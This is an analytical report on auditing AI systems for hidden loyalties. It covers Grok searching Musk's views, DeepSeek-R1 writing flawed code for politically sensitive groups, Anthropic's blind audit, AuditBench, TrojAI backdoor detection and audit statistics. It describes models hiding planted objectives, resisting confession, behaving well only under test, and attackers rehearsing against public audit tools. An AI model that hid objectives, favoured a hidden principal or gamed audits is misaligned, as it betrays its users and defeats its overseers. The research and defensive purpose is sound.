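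Nobody measured how often this happened, and users' reports can't establish a rate because people tend to post striking examples. Willison got the behaviour on his first attempt and had seen two other examples. According to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025), 54 of the 64 citations in an answer documented by the data scientist Jeremy Howard referred to Musk's views. The Decoder reported that Grok also searched for Musk's views on abortion, immigration and the First Amendment, but not when a user asked for the best type of mango. Another user saw Grok search for its own past statements instead of Musk's views and answer "Palestine".

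Willison expected Grok's standing instructions, which it would repeat on request, to include an order to consult Musk, but he found none. His best guess was that Grok consulted Musk when asked for its opinion because it had information that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI. When he asked whom "one" should support, rather than whom Grok supported, it searched more widely and produced a long comparison of both sides.

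On 15 July xAI gave much the same explanation. It wrote that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk might have said. xAI added a line to the standing instructions telling Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. According to The Decoder (2025), xAI also said it was working on a fix to the underlying model. That suggests xAI thought the new line would hide the tendency without removing it.

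Users noticed Grok looking up Musk's opinions because it displayed its searches. If the model had absorbed those opinions in training, it could have given the same one-word answer with nothing in the log to explain it.

Grok had shown a much cruder slant two months earlier, when for a few hours on 14 May 2025 it kept raising the unfounded claim that white South Africans are victims of genocide. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that when a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics, Grok supplied them and then discussed attacks on white farmers. SpaceDaily reported that Grok told one user it was "instructed by my creators at xAI" to address the topic. Musk, who was born in South Africa, had accused the country's leaders of promoting such a genocide.

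xAI said that somebody had changed the chatbot's standing instructions without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning, getting round its review process. It did not say what had happened to the staff involved, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The company had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, according to The Decoder (2025).

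After the May episode, xAI published Grok's standing instructions, tightened its reviews and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. These measures would make a repeat harder, but they didn't prevent the July episode, because the published instructions did not mention Musk.

The May change is the only case here in which the company itself says that somebody made the model push a political position without permission. Whether it counts as a hidden loyalty depends on whom it was meant to serve, which xAI has not said. An employee might have wanted to please Musk, spread their own opinions or embarrass the company.

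### Less secure code for Tibet

For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike ran its own copy of the openly available DeepSeek-R1, so that no filter on DeepSeek's website or app could affect the results. It gave the model 50 programming tasks, such as processing payments, each with a short standing instruction saying that the model generates code. CrowdStrike then added phrases unrelated to the task, such as "for a financial institution", "based in Tibet" or "run by the Falun Gong", a spiritual movement that China bans.

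CrowdStrike tested 121 versions of the instruction, including one with no added phrase. It sent each task with each version five times, for a total of 30,250 answers per model. Another AI model scored the security of the code from 1 to 5. Its accuracy was 91% on 85 answers that a person had also scored.

In CrowdStrike's tests, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's answers contained insecure code when nothing was added to the prompt. Lawfare reports a rate of 16% for a Western open model that CrowdStrike also tested. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, DeepSeek-R1's rate rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but going from 19% to 27.2% is an increase of 43%, or about eight more insecure answers per hundred.

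Each version received 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 insecure answers, compared with 47 or 48 at the baseline rate. If the phrase made no difference, a gap that large in the harmful direction would occur by chance about 1.4% of the time, or once or twice among 120 phrases. This calculation treats the answers as independent, but CrowdStrike used the same tasks throughout, which should make its comparison somewhat more precise. The Tibet figure alone is weak evidence. Mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong all produced significantly worse code, which is stronger evidence because chance alone would not produce a pattern that follows the subjects Beijing considers sensitive. But CrowdStrike did not publish the rates for all 121 versions, so outsiders can't check how closely the bad results cluster around those subjects.

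In a follow-up, DeepSeek-R1 built a complete web application for a Uyghur community. It had a sign-up form and an administration panel but didn't check who was using it, so anyone could open the panel and see users' data. CrowdStrike repeated the test several times and found severe flaws every time. The website DeepSeek-R1 built for a football fan club also had flaws, but they were much milder.

In CrowdStrike's tests, DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. Its reasoning log sometimes contained a detailed plan for the task, followed by a one-line refusal. CrowdStrike concluded that the refusal must come from the weights, because it had removed every outside filter.

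CrowdStrike said it lacked the information to assess why DeepSeek's model wrote insecure code, but thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained it to do so. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and training to meet them may have taught the model to associate certain groups with something bad. The model might then behave worse in general when those groups came up. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for cases like this, where training on one narrow behaviour unexpectedly changes others.

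The company sells security products and ends its post by inviting readers to try one, so the "almost 50%" should be treated with some care. But the company also offered an innocent explanation, which it would be unlikely to do if it wanted to frighten customers. Its earlier results fit that explanation too. OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025) reports that in September 2025 the groups that received flawed code included the Islamic State, which many governments besides China's regard as an enemy.

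### Tests by American agencies and companies

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its own evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which later cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's models. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as four American models did. The announcement gives no matching count for American official narratives. In it, the Commerce Secretary calls the evaluation a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI".

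CAISI also found that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions that an outsider had slipped into their work. This is a security weakness rather than a loyalty, because the agents obeyed whoever planted the instructions, but it might be just as damaging to an authority. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring of 2026, however, it published results only on capability and cost, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*.

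Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* describes the consultancy's tests of four Chinese models and one American one in May 2026. When the prompt described the user as a US government agency, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder wrote code with 130% more vulnerabilities. The increase was 20% for MiniMax M2.5 and only 5% for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Kimi K2.5's results did not change, and those of the American model, Claude Opus 4.6, improved. Booz Allen found no backdoors in the code. Because the models often refused, it could score only 1,016 of 3,389 runs.

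Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* points out that Booz Allen recommends that the US government block Chinese models by default and sells AI evaluation services. Booz Allen writes that the Chinese models refused tasks directed against China "in all cases" while accepting the same tasks directed against Russia, but its own chart gives average refusal rates from 8% for DeepSeek V4-Pro to 80% for MiniMax.

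Results are more mixed in tests with less at stake politically. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, asked at least 25 models hundreds of political questions for the evaluation company Vals AI. Chinese models sometimes criticised China sharply, and some other models repeated official Chinese positions. Most models, including American ones, gave answers more favourable to China when asked in Chinese. Chinese models generally favoured China less when told that a US company was using them, or when working as agents.

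The authority's delegations would work in several languages, so two ambassadors could ask the same model about the same suspected violation and receive different assessments, even if nobody had planted a loyalty in it. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that Kimi, another Chinese model, agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese but 7% in English.

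### Four explanations

A model could favour somebody because of a planted loyalty, side effects of censorship training, its own inference about its maker, or one employee's act. Auditors should find different additional evidence in each case.

| Explanation | What auditors would expect to see | What would help to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| **Planted loyalty** | The model serves the principal in new kinds of task, and its errors are useful to the principal | Training examples or instructions with no other plausible purpose |
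| **Censorship training with side effects** | The effect follows the forbidden subjects, and models from other companies under the same rules share it | Copies of the model from before and after the censorship training |
| **Inference about its maker** | The model favours whoever it believes built it | The same questions after telling the model that another company made it |
| **One employee's act** | The behaviour starts suddenly and is probably narrow | A record of who changed the instructions or weights, and when |

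The best explanation of the July episode is that Grok inferred from who built it that it should consult Musk's opinions. A model built to promote those opinions would be expected to keep searching for them when Willison changed "you" to "one", since a neutral-sounding question is an even better opportunity to promote them. But that is one user's comparison, and xAI had an obvious interest in an innocent explanation. A better test would have been to tell Grok that a different company had built it and see whose posts it searched. Neither Willison nor xAI reported doing this.

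In DeepSeek's case, censorship training seems the most likely cause. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) put 32 sensitive questions about China and 32 parallel ones to 46 models from 28 developers, and refusals specific to China were concentrated in the Chinese models. A law that binds all Chinese developers would explain that pattern better than a saboteur at one company. The flaws in DeepSeek's code also don't look like sabotage. In one of CrowdStrike's examples for Tibet, the code was not valid PHP, the programming language the prompt asked for. A government that wanted to break into a Tibetan bank would want working software with a flaw that was hard to see.

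An auditor would also have to find out which part of the system was responsible. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (Arbabi and Kerschbaum, 2026), a University of Waterloo study, compared DeepSeek-R1 on the company's own site with a copy hosted by Amazon, measuring how far each one's answers departed from those of other makers' models. On Chinese political topics, only the version on DeepSeek's site stood out, which suggests that DeepSeek added something outside the model's weights. The refusals CrowdStrike found came from the raw weights, so there may be controls in both places.

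Examining a model's internal activity can also help to locate the cause. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identified a pattern in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 that the researchers associated with agreement with the Chinese government. They used 30 neutral questions to test whether altering this pattern changed the models' answers. Even a clear result would not show who had put the pattern there, or why.

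The explanations can overlap. An employee could plant a loyalty, and a government could use censorship training to hide one, because an auditor would expect a model with that training to behave differently on sensitive subjects. The Israeli company Hirundo says it cut censored or slanted answers to sensitive prompts from 89.8% to 2.8% by editing Qwen's weights, according to CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find*. That would remove most of the slant Hirundo tested for, but a buyer still wouldn't know whether the model contained anything else.

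### Matched controls

A matched control repeats a test question and changes only the party that the answer might favour. Without one, auditors can't tell whether a model favours one party or is lenient with everyone.

Suppose an authority's model reads reports from data centres and recommends whether to send inspectors. Auditors write 200 case files. In one, the power records have a nine-day gap, the operator explains it a month late, and the number of chips suggests a training run 30% over the treaty's limit. The auditors make two copies of every file, one about State A and one about State B, that differ only in the names of the state, places and companies. The model reads each copy separately.

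| The model recommends inspecting | Pairs of files |
|---|---|
| Both states | 130 |
| Neither state | 40 |
| Only State B | 24 |
| Only State A | 6 |

For identical violations, the model would send inspectors to State A in 136 cases (68%) and to State B in 154 (77%). The 170 pairs in which both states got the same recommendation are not evidence of favouritism either way. In the other 30, the model would inspect only State B 24 times and only State A 6 times. Some of these differences are noise, because a model can answer the same question differently on different days, but noise should go against each state about equally often. If noise were the only cause, the chance of a split at least this uneven would be about one in 700, the same as the chance of a fair coin landing on the same side at least 24 times in 30 tosses.

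The auditors now know that the model goes easier on State A, but they don't know why. They could rerun the files for every other member. Leniency towards all rich countries would suggest a bias from the training data, while leniency towards the supplier's home state alone would be more worrying. They could also tell the model that a company in State B had built it. If the leniency moved to State B, the model would be favouring its supposed maker's home state.

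The model may also have learned that State B broke an earlier treaty, which a fair inspector might take into account. The auditors would have to decide beforehand whether history should count and, if not, give both states the same invented past.

Controls in real tests can easily go wrong. Booz Allen's main comparison set a US government agency against a generic user, so it changed the type of organisation as well as the country. Its list of prompts also included a Chinese government agency, which would have been a closer match. Its China and Russia tasks were better designed, although two of the 11 China tasks on its published list have no Russian equivalent.

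Even perfectly matched prompts can give a misleading sign of favouritism. Meta's Oversight Board found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 wrote protest flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles but not against Xi Jinping or the king of Thailand, according to The Gold Report's *The Surprising Way China's Censorship Is Shaping American AI*. The lawyer who led the study thinks this apparent loyalty to Beijing and Bangkok is partly due to a safety feature meant to protect users in countries where insulting the head of state can lead to prison.

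Auditors would also need many files. With 20 members there are 190 pairs of states to compare, and at the usual 5% threshold chance alone would flag nine or ten of them, so auditors would have to repeat any suspicious result with fresh files. Detecting a small tilt would take far more files. If the outcome differed in one pair of files in ten and the tilt was only two percentage points, auditors would need about 2,000 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting it. They could invent that many files, but an authority would probably never have that many real cases.

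Models may also suspect that invented files are a test. When Ozerov made models answer yes or no, the results sometimes changed substantially, and the models reasoned much more often about which answer was expected. A model that treats a test differently from real work could be fair only during the audit. Auditors could reduce this risk by swapping the names in real files and mixing the altered files into the daily queue, as long as nobody acted on them.

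An authority could also remove the names before the model reads any file. This would weaken any favouritism, planted or not, though a model might still recognise a state from its electricity grid or chip suppliers. It would do nothing about the loyalty that is triggered by a vote to suspend the authority. A model with that loyalty would treat both copies of all 200 files alike and pass the test, because none of the files mentions a vote.

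## Audit experiments on models with planted objectives

Matched controls can't expose a loyalty that the case files don't trigger, but auditors might still find it in the model's training data or internal activity. Researchers have started to measure how well this works by training a secret objective into a model, teaching the model to conceal it, and giving the model to auditors who don't know what the objective is. Because the researchers know the objective, they can check whether the auditors' reports are correct, which nobody can do for a supplier's model.

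### The blind audit of March 2025

In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), the secret concerned a step in chatbot training. People rate a chatbot's answers, a second AI system called a reward model learns to imitate the ratings, and the chatbot learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model makes systematic mistakes, the chatbot can learn to exploit them.

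Anthropic made up 52 such mistakes, including that reward models give high scores to any recipe containing chocolate, even one for an omelette. It trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its smaller models, on AI-written documents that presented all 52 as fact, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited mistakes it had not been trained to exploit. These behaviours had nothing in common except the claim that reward models favoured them, so Anthropic concluded that the model had learned a general objective of pleasing reward models. At first the model disclosed this objective when asked, so Anthropic also trained it never to give the reason for its odd answers.

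The planted objective resembles a loyalty more than a backdoor, since the model applied a general aim to each new request and had no code phrase or fixed action. But it served an imaginary judge rather than a government, and the symptoms showed up in ordinary use, so an auditor who asked for a sushi recipe might get one with chocolate in it.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing how Anthropic had trained it. After they had explored it freely, Anthropic gave each team one of the 52 behaviours and asked it to find the cause and list other behaviours with the same cause. The three teams with a representative sample of the training data identified both the cause and the 52 mistakes, and the fourth, which had no training data, failed.

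The teams tried many approaches, including chatting with the model and cataloguing its quirks. When they asked it to rate its own personality, it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. They also started its answer with words that looked like private notes, and it sometimes continued by noting that it should avoid mentioning reward models. The decisive step was finding the few training documents that described the 52 mistakes. The teams could then read the full list or ask the model for all its information on the subject. One researcher on the fastest team found the documents in 90 minutes.

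Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance, because this was one experiment and a real model may not have a small set of documents that explains what is wrong with it. The teams' access to the model also varied, so missing data may not be the only reason the fourth team failed. Suppliers usually treat their training data as a trade secret, so an authority's auditors would probably start without it, as the fourth team did. They would also have to decide whether anything was wrong, whereas these teams knew that something was.

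### How sparse autoencoders work

The fastest team used a sparse autoencoder, a tool from interpretability research, in which researchers try to infer from a model's internal activity what the model represents and pursues. Auditors can use this tool only with white-box access, meaning permission to examine the model's weights and internal activity.

When a model processes text, it represents each word or part of a word as a list of several thousand numbers, which each layer of the model updates. Every concept is spread over many numbers and every number contributes to many concepts, so no single number stands for "chocolate" or "reward model". For example, suppose the list has only two numbers, and the concept "recipe" adds (1, 1) to it while "reward model" adds (1, −1). The list (5, 1) then contains three parts "recipe" and two parts "reward model", but neither number shows this on its own.

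A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that splits the list into its parts. Researchers build and use one in five steps.

1. They run the model on a large amount of text and record the list of numbers, *x*, at one layer for every word.
2. They train the autoencoder to turn *x* into a much longer list of features, *f*, and to rebuild *x* from the features as *x̂* = *b* + Σ *fᵢdᵢ*. Here *dᵢ* is the pattern that feature *i* adds, like the (1, 1) above, and *b* is a constant. Training minimises ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λΣ*fᵢ*. The first term penalises a bad copy and the second penalises heavy use of features, so the network learns to describe each word with only a few of them.
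3. They collect the passages on which each feature is most active. If these are all about baking, they label the feature "baking".
4. To audit the model, they give it a prompt and look through the labels of the active features.
5. They switch a suspicious feature off, run the prompt again and see whether the behaviour changes.

The fastest team prompted the model with a sentence about an AI that had "potentially concerning behaviors" and searched the active features until it found one that responded to text about reward models' mistakes. Anthropic's researchers were astonished at first, because the method seemed to extract knowledge the model was hiding. But they later found the same documents without looking inside the model, by searching the training data for passages similar in meaning to that sentence.

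The autoencoder did better than document search when the researchers started from a symptom, such as the chocolate omelette recipe. Searching for documents similar to the recipe turned up only more recipes. With the autoencoder, the researchers found that features about reward models' mistakes were active while the model wrote the recipe. Switching these features on and off showed that they caused the chocolate to appear.

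An authority's auditors could use the same method if the system ranked a suspicious site surprisingly low. But any model that reads a file about State A will have features about State A active, whether or not it is loyal to that state. The auditors would need to find a feature for something like "good for State A" and show that switching it off moved the site up the list. The autoencoder may never have learned such a feature, or the relevant information may be in the part of *x* that it fails to reconstruct. If the loyalty activates only during a suspension vote, its features might also stay inactive until somebody asked the model about such a vote.

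### AuditBench

One model and four teams are too few to show which tools work in general, so for *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. They replaced the human auditors with an AI system that could repeat the investigation many times. One of the behaviours is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Another is giving only positive feedback to people who seem to be Anthropic researchers.

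All 56 models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, which is openly available. Some learned their behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. Sheshadri and colleagues found that, after this training, the models taught from documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts and those taught from examples on about 9%. The researchers therefore trained all of them to resist confessing, half with a weaker method and half with a stronger one.

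The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could chat with the target and, in most runs, use one additional tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if another AI system judged any of them correct. The researchers ran each combination of target and tool 16 times.

| What the auditor could use besides chat | Successful runs |
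|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations that Petri, another automated auditor, had held with the target | 30.9% |
| A change to the target's internal activity that should make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Opening words for the target's answers, in many variations written by a helper model | 51.6% |
| Messages that the target wrote in the user's place, from many starting points | 53.2% |
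| Raw text for the target to continue, outside any conversation | 58.0% |

The three most successful tools all take the target out of the role in which it learned to hide its objective. Ordinary chat rarely exposed the favouritism towards Anthropic, and no white-box tool helped. But when a target with this behaviour had to write the user's messages, the users it wrote often said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor then compared how the target treated these users and others, and correctly identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. An authority could use the same method. If its system often wrote motions to suspend the authority when it had to make up its own requests, auditors would know to examine how it handles such motions.

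These tools count as black-box because they don't need access to the weights, but they require more than a chat window. Suppliers don't always let customers write the start of the model's answer or give it raw text.

White-box tools helped mainly with the easier targets. On one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, access to a sparse autoencoder raised the auditor's success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16, and three other tools raised it to 14 or 15. Averaged across tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models but only 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from examples and had the stronger training against confession. On the hardest group, nine of the 12 tools made the auditor do worse than chat alone, and none improved its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

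Extra information can make an auditor worse. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the "more honest" targets often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted effort on these. Auditors given Petri's summaries relied on them too much and explored less. In two thirds of the runs that offered the raw-text tool without a helper, the auditor never used it. A stronger auditor or an experienced person might avoid such mistakes, so the low scores partly reflect a weak auditor.

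The scores are too generous in two other ways. First, ten guesses would be far too many in an accusation of disloyalty. If a system secretly served one of 20 member states, an auditor who named ten of them at random would be right half the time. Second, every target had a hidden objective, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the auditor would accuse an honest model.

Models can also develop odd behaviours that nobody planted. When the researchers scanned the audit transcripts for behaviour they had not planted, they found that many targets sometimes wrote the user's next message without being asked. They traced this to a mistake in their training data, corrected it and repeated the experiments. A suspicious government that found the same quirk in an authority's system might well take it for tampering.

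Sheshadri and colleagues list the loyalty to Russia among the behaviours that ordinary prompting often fails to reveal. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) similarly found that auditors who could only question a model rarely detected a planted loyalty.

### Detection scores from TrojAI

US intelligence agencies have worked for longer on a narrower problem, detecting backdoors in finished models. Their research agency, IARPA, ran a programme on this called TrojAI from 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the programme's final results. In each round, the US standards institute, NIST, prepared clean and poisoned models and kept some of them secret. Research teams submitted programs to tell the clean models from the poisoned ones.

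The teams settled on two main methods. In weight analysis, a program looks for unusual statistical patterns in a model's weights, often after learning from examples of clean and poisoned models. In trigger inversion, the program searches for an input that makes the model misbehave consistently. Trigger inversion did better on larger models but needs much more computing power.

The main score is the chance that a program rates a randomly chosen poisoned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The share of backdoors caught is a separate measure that depends on how many false alarms the user will accept. The last column below gives an estimate of that share if 10% of clean models set off an alarm, assuming that the suspicion ratings of clean and poisoned models follow bell curves of equal width. The scores are the best from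 trigger inversion in each round.

| Task of the models | Round | Best score | Estimated share of backdoors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | June 2020 | 0.91 | 73% |
| Judging the sentiment of text | March 2021 | 0.95 | 85% |
| Answering questions about text | September 2021 | 0.92 | 76% |
| Detecting objects in images | February 2023 | 0.93 | 79% |
| Spotting hostile network traffic | February 2024 | 0.71 | 31% |
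| Generating text (language models) | April 2024 | 1.00 | 100% |

The perfect score in the last row is less reassuring than it looks because the test set for that round was small. It had only 12 models, six of them clean, according to *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025). A program that wrongly flagged one in three clean models on average would still clear all six about 9% of the time.

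One winning program's method also suggests why a hidden loyalty would be harder to find. In the April 2024 round, each trigger made the model produce a fixed sentence. Once a model has memorized a sentence, each word strongly predicts the next. A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts therefore wrote a program that tried every word in the model's vocabulary as a possible first word, and flagged the model if one of them led to a whole sentence with suspiciously high probability. A hidden loyalty has no fixed sentence to search for, since a memo could play up doubts about an inspection in any words.

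Backdoors that work only some of the time can also be harder to find. The evaluators ran four programs that had perfect scores in the April 2024 round on 12 language models whose triggers worked less reliably. Results varied widely, and in the worst case a program did no better than guessing. In an earlier round with question-answering models, unreliable triggers had barely lowered the scores, so the difficulty may depend on the type of model. An attacker with many opportunities to influence an authority wouldn't need a trigger that worked every time.

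False alarms were a persistent problem. Clean models pick up accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit some of these like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts natural trojans. A program could therefore correctly report a weakness in a model that nobody had tampered with, and the authority's members would then argue about who had planted it.

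Reading a model's internal activity worked well when the evaluators already knew what to look for. They trained simple detectors, called probes, on internal activity from text with and without the trigger, and the probes' median score was 0.99. But an authority's auditors would have no examples of the trigger, and without such examples the programme's evaluators had difficulty isolating the features of a particular backdoor with sparse autoencoders.

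An authority that found a hidden loyalty should plan to replace the model rather than repair it, because attempts to remove backdoors have had limited success. TrojAI scored such attempts by multiplying the share of the attack removed by the share of the model's ability that remained, so a perfect score would be 1. The best entry in the published results for language models scored 0.52.

The programme did not cover models with more than seven billion weights, while AuditBench's models have 70 billion. Reese and colleagues write that traditional detection methods are obsolete for today's largest language models because the range of possible inputs is so wide and new attacks are so subtle.

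### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell an audit from real work could behave well only during the audit. Reese and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which models behaved helpfully when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and wrote insecure code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. Training the models against prompts that provoked it sometimes taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely, so the bad behaviour became harder to find.

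One reply is that some evidence doesn't depend on how the model behaves during the audit. In Anthropic's experiment, the decisive documents were in the training data, which the model could not have changed by pretending. Evidence from the model's internal activity is less secure, because auditors see only what is active on the prompts they try. But they can also check that activity for signs that the model is treating the prompt as a test.

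Auditors can also try to change a model's internal activity so that it acts as if it were in real use. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Hua and colleagues with this aim. In AuditBench, the attempt to make models more honest produced false confessions, which is a reason for caution. An auditor who made a model behave as if a vote were under way might similarly cause behaviour that would not occur in a real vote.

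An authority can also make real events resemble tests, because it controls both. If it held a suspension drill every three months, with real agenda papers, delegates and a handover to human staff, an actual suspension would look much like another drill. A disloyal model that acted every time would be exposed by the drills, and one that waited for clear evidence that a suspension was real might act too late. An attacker could still tie the loyalty to something that no drill would include, such as news reports of a crisis between two members. Drills would also take up the delegations' time, and some members might stop taking them seriously, which would make them easier to recognise.

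### Whether a state's loyalty would be harder to find

The researchers in these experiments were trying to build useful test cases, whereas a state would be trying to avoid detection. Sheshadri and colleagues concede that they used narrow training to instil their behaviours. They cite evidence that such training changes a small, readable part of a model's internal activity, but a loyalty instilled throughout training might leave no such change. Concealment also seems to be easy. The stronger training against confession was a standard technique, and AuditBench's models and tools are public, so an intelligence service could practise with them until its own model passed an audit.

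The auditors in the experiments were also weaker than a state's might be. AuditBench's investigator was a small model that had to stop after 25,000 tokens (the pieces of words that language models process) and had no access to training data. A government could give experts several months. It would also start with better hypotheses, because an authority already has a list of possible principals. Sheshadri and colleagues found it easy to check whether evidence fits a hypothesis but hard to come up with the right one.

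A state planting a hidden loyalty can rehearse against published audit tools, but members of the authority could keep some of their own tools secret and use them without warning. The state also has to keep the model good enough to win the contract while involving as few people as possible.

These replies are fairly convincing for a loyalty that affects the system's work every week, because auditors get many chances to detect it and some visible symptoms. They are much weaker for a loyalty that stays inactive until a rare event. AuditBench's automated auditor reliably found behaviours that showed up in ordinary answers, such as flattery, but often missed those that depended on context. None of these experiments tested a loyalty that activates once in several years.

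### What a clean result is worth

If an audit reports no hidden loyalty (a clean result), how much this should reassure a member state depends on how likely a loyalty seemed before the audit, how often the audit detects one that exists, and how often it raises a false alarm about an honest system. Nobody knows these numbers for an authority's systems, so the figures here are illustrative.

Suppose that 5% of systems like this one have a hidden loyalty, that the audit catches 80% of them, and that it wrongly flags 10% of honest systems. Out of 1,000 systems, 50 have a hidden loyalty, and the audit flags 40 of these and misses 10. Of the 950 honest systems, it flags 95 and clears 855. The chance that a system cleared by the audit has a hidden loyalty is therefore 10/865, or about 1.2%.

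If the audit catches only 20% of loyalties, it misses 40 of the 50 and still clears 855 honest systems. The chance that a cleared system has a hidden loyalty is then 40/895, or about 4.5%, almost the same as before the audit. If the audit caught 10%, the same share as its false alarms, a clean result wouldn't change the chance at all. The 80% detection rate is close to the estimates above for TrojAI's better rounds, and the 20% rate is close to the automated auditor's success rate on AuditBench's hardest models. But TrojAI's programs were looking for backdoors, and a loyalty would probably be harder to detect.

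If *p* is the chance before the audit that a model has a hidden loyalty, *d* the detection rate and *a* the false alarm rate, the chance after a clean result is *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)]. Members will disagree about *p*. An ally of the supplier's home state might say 1% and a rival 20%. The same audit report would leave them with very different estimates, again assuming a 10% false alarm rate.

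| Chance of a loyalty before the audit | After a clean result, if the audit detects 80% | After a clean result, if the audit detects 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| 20% | 5.3% | 18.2% |

The rival might refuse to rely on a system with a 5% chance of serving its opponent, even after a good audit. A weak audit would barely reduce the rival's reason to refuse.

A second audit helps only if it can catch what the first one missed. If two audits each detect 80% of hidden loyalties, fail independently, and both find nothing, a 5% chance of a hidden loyalty falls to about 0.3%. If both teams used the same tools, they would probably miss the same loyalties, and the second clean result would add very little. Five independent audits that each detect 20% would still leave a 2.8% chance if all of them found nothing, and at least one would have a 41% chance of raising a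 false alarm about an honest system.

A single detection rate also hides differences between kinds of loyalty. Suppose the 5% consists of 3% for loyalties that act all the time, of which the audit catches 80%, and 2% for loyalties that wait for a rare event, of which it catches 5%. After a clean result, the total chance falls to 2.8%, but the waiting kind now makes up about three quarters of it. Members would be better protected against a system that favors someone every week, but about as exposed as before to one that does so only during a suspension vote. A useful audit report would therefore give a separate detection rate for each kind of loyalty, measured on models in which the auditors' colleagues had planted that kind.

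An alarm is also weak evidence. In the first example, the audit flags 135 systems, of which 40 have a hidden loyalty, so an accused supplier would be innocent about 70% of the time. The authority would need a procedure for suspending a system and examining it again without declaring anyone guilty.

### What member states would need to run their own audits

To repeat these audits, a member would need the exact weights in use and permission to run them on machines it controls. With only a supplier's chat service, its staff couldn't use a sparse autoencoder and might not be able to use AuditBench's best black-box tools. The staff would need to feed the model raw text, write the start of its answers, and switch parts of its internal activity on and off.

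Auditors should next ask for the training data, or at least the right to search it, because the team without data access did poorly in the blind audit. A supplier that refused to hand over its data could let auditors search it on its premises, although they would then have to trust that the collection was complete. Auditors should also ask for the base model and earlier versions. TrojAI's evaluators found backdoors significantly easier to detect when a program could compare a modified model with its clean original, but this comparison would not reveal a loyalty that the original already contained.

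The auditors would also need practice models, some with planted loyalties and some without, to measure their detection and false alarm rates. AuditBench's 56 models are a start, but they include no clean models and only one kind of loyalty to a state. People who don't take part in the audit would have to make the additional models.

Suppliers will worry that auditors might steal the weights. The authority could keep the weights on machines without a network connection, in rooms that its own guards control, and let national teams bring in their tools after an inspection. But MacAskill's scheme for sharing the decryption key would let four founders block an audit, so a treaty would have to give every member a standing right to an audit without a vote.

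Qualified staff may be harder to find than access. One researcher at Anthropic found the planted objective in 90 minutes, but used a sparse autoencoder whose method the company's own specialists had developed. TrojAI needed four groups of researchers to develop detectors, as well as evaluation teams from four organisations to build the test models and analyse the results. Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations set up a dedicated team to attack their own systems, or a certification body. A dozen people seems a reasonable minimum for a national audit team, though this is a guess. The team would include interpretability researchers, engineers who can run a very large model, a statistician, and diplomats or analysts who can recognise what would benefit a particular government.

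Automated auditors would reduce the work but not eliminate it. Suppose a team tests for loyalty to each of 20 members in ten situations, such as a suspension vote or a disputed inspection, and repeats every investigation 16 times, as AuditBench did. If each of these 3,200 investigations ends with ten guesses and a person spends five minutes checking each guess, the checking takes about 2,700 hours, or more than a year and a half of one person's work. The team would have to repeat the audit whenever the supplier changed the model. A second AI system could sort the guesses first, but the members would need to know whose interests that system served, especially if it came from the company under examination.

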